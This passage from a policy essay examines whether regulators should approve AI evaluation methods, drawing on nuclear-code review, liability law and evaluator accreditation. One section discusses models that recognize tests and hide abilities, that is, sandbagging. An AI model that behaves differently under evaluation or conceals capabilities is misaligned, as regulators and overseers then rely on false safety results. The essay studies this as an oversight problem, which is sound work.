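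The specimen doesn't justify the 8-hour threshold. The regulator would need separate evidence for that, because approving a way to measure time horizons doesn't establish which horizon is dangerous. A model with a horizon of 1.5 hours would still succeed on about 16 percent of 8-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as in the earlier example of METR's formula. Whether that's acceptable depends on what someone could do with those successes.

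### Rare harms and missing measurements

Critics of the comparison with nuclear safety can point out that the NRC had measurements to check its computer codes against, while evaluators have no such measurements for the worst harms from AI. To show with 95 percent confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, the rate used in the earlier example, an evaluator would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a single case. The result would hold only if the tests resembled the model's later work.

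Nuclear codes also predict accidents that nobody has staged, partly because the conservation laws hold in a power station just as they do in a small test rig. Evaluators know of no comparable law that connects a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. AI evaluation methods are more like the fitted formulas for boiling, which NRC staff don't trust outside the range of the experimental data.

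One reply is to apply that rule to AI too, and approve methods only for claims that someone can check. Evaluators can compare a horizon with performance on new tasks, and a model's rate of leaked addresses in tests with its rate in use. Kalkar and colleagues propose roughly this when they separate measurable requirements from the rest.

I think this reply works for tests of ability and of common failures. It doesn't work for tests of whether a model would do something catastrophic, which is what worries people most, because scoped approval would give those tests a supporting role or none. Approving tests for only the easier questions could still do harm if officials came to treat those tests as covering all of safety, so the record would have to list the questions that no approved method can answer.

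### Reviews slower than models

Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company could release seven models during a review as long as the NRC's second review of CMS5.

The regulator would review the method rather than each model, which keeps this problem from being fatal. One approval can serve for many models, as one approval of CMS5 serves for many reactor cores. An approval worded "for GPT-5" would be out of date within months, whereas one for horizons up to 16 hours would still apply to any new model in that range.

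But methods also become outdated, as the hardest part of FrontierMath did. Kalkar and colleagues add that a method can become unsuitable even when the AI system hasn't changed, because new evidence may reveal behaviour that the method misses. They don't say how often regulators should reconsider a method.

A regulator could save time by agreeing on the rules for new versions in advance, as in the specimen. It could also approve the procedure for writing and checking tasks, and let evaluators replace the tasks. But if a first review takes more than about six months, a regulator would probably do better to skip short-lived benchmarks and concentrate on methods that evaluators can extend.

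### Models that react, and margins without a unit

Unlike a fuel rod, an AI model may recognize a test and change its behaviour. Adding a margin to the test result doesn't help much, because the model could be hiding anywhere from a little of an ability to nearly all of it.

The specimen seems to break the rule of giving less weight to favourable results, because a low result lets a model skip a review. It assumes that weaker models are worse at hiding what they can do. This is plausible, but the approval should state that it is an assumption. The companion analyses might catch a model that hides an ability clumsily. If experts found clear signs that a weak model was hiding an ability, the regulator should suspend the approval.

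A margin also needs a suitable unit, such as euros for bank capital. Time horizon is one of the few AI measures that has one, because it is in hours, which an evaluator can multiply. For many other tests, a margin makes little sense. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 2 percent of test conversations and the limit is 3 percent, tightening the limit to 2.5 percent wouldn't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, because the evaluator doesn't know how much better it behaves.

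Where there's no meaningful unit, a regulator can restrict the method's use instead, as the European Medicines Agency did with AIM-NASH. The objection therefore rules out only one kind of condition for most AI tests.

### Entrenched tests and shelter from blame

Official approval could keep a weak test in use after researchers had found a better one. The old fuel codes stayed in use partly because plants' licences named them. An AI law that named a benchmark would create the same difficulty, and would give developers good reason to train their models for that benchmark.

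The legal problem is fairly simple to fix. A law can require "a currently approved method" and let the regulator keep the list, an arrangement much like General Electric's umbrella document. Training for the test is harder to prevent. Evaluators can keep the tasks secret and regularly replace some of them, but outsiders then have more trouble finding faulty tasks, such as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The regulator would therefore need to give a few independent auditors access to the tasks.

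Approval could also shield developers from liability for their mistakes. Under an early draft of California's SB 813, courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. California dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Connecticut lets the developer present a verification only for harms within the approved scope.

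Both states give developers some reward for an outside check without settling who is to blame. Connecticut's version fits scoped approval better, because under it a narrow test gives only narrow protection. A judge or jury might still give an official-looking certificate more weight than it deserves, and neither law has been in force long enough to show whether this happens.

Developers could also look for lenient evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. SB 813 allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the company could still hire a different IVO the next year. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund whose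 administrator chooses the evaluator. Approving methods would also help a little, since a lenient evaluator couldn't simply choose an easier test.

### Accrediting evaluators, setting outcomes or waiting

Many supporters of IVOs would prefer the government to approve evaluators but not their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verification organizations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods, while the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

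A good evaluator could drop a faulty benchmark within a week if it didn't have to ask permission. This is an advantage in a field where tests go out of date quickly. The NRC's 2026 proposal on method changes relies on similar trust in qualified organizations.

But Kalkar and colleagues point out that using a method competently doesn't make the method valid. Even a careful evaluator would have marked correct solutions as wrong if it had relied on the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Revoking a licence after a failure works well if failures are frequent and easy to trace. If the failures are rare disasters, an evaluator could use a poor method for years before anyone found out. It therefore makes sense to accredit evaluators for everything they do, and to review methods separately when an important decision will depend on the result.

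Another approach is for the government to set the outcomes and let others work out how to achieve them. In a statement from Fathom, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University describes the Connecticut law this way, saying that the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify whether companies meet them. This could work very well for leaked addresses, because a regulator could count the leaks without needing to consider how the company tried to prevent them.

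The outcome specified in the FRONTIER Act is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, which nobody can count. An IVO would have to infer it from tests and documents, so the quality of those tests would matter as much as before. An outcome duty can define what evaluators look for, but when harms are rare, someone still has to judge their methods.

Advocates of quick action tend to underrate the case for waiting for better science. A bad standard can be harder to remove than to avoid, and few people have the expertise to review these methods. Illinois has built in some delay, perhaps for similar reasons. Its audits start in 2028, which gives people about a year and a half to develop the expertise that the law requires, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

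Companies already use these tests to decide what to release, and if regulators wait, companies will keep doing so under whatever conditions they choose. A regulator could take a smaller step and publish a list of methods with a status for each, as the EPA does with AERMOD's alpha and beta options. The list would give the evidence for each method, the range it covers and any known faults, and would have no legal force at first. California's agency will receive a list of proposed methods from every organization that applies under SB 813, so it could probably begin without a new law.
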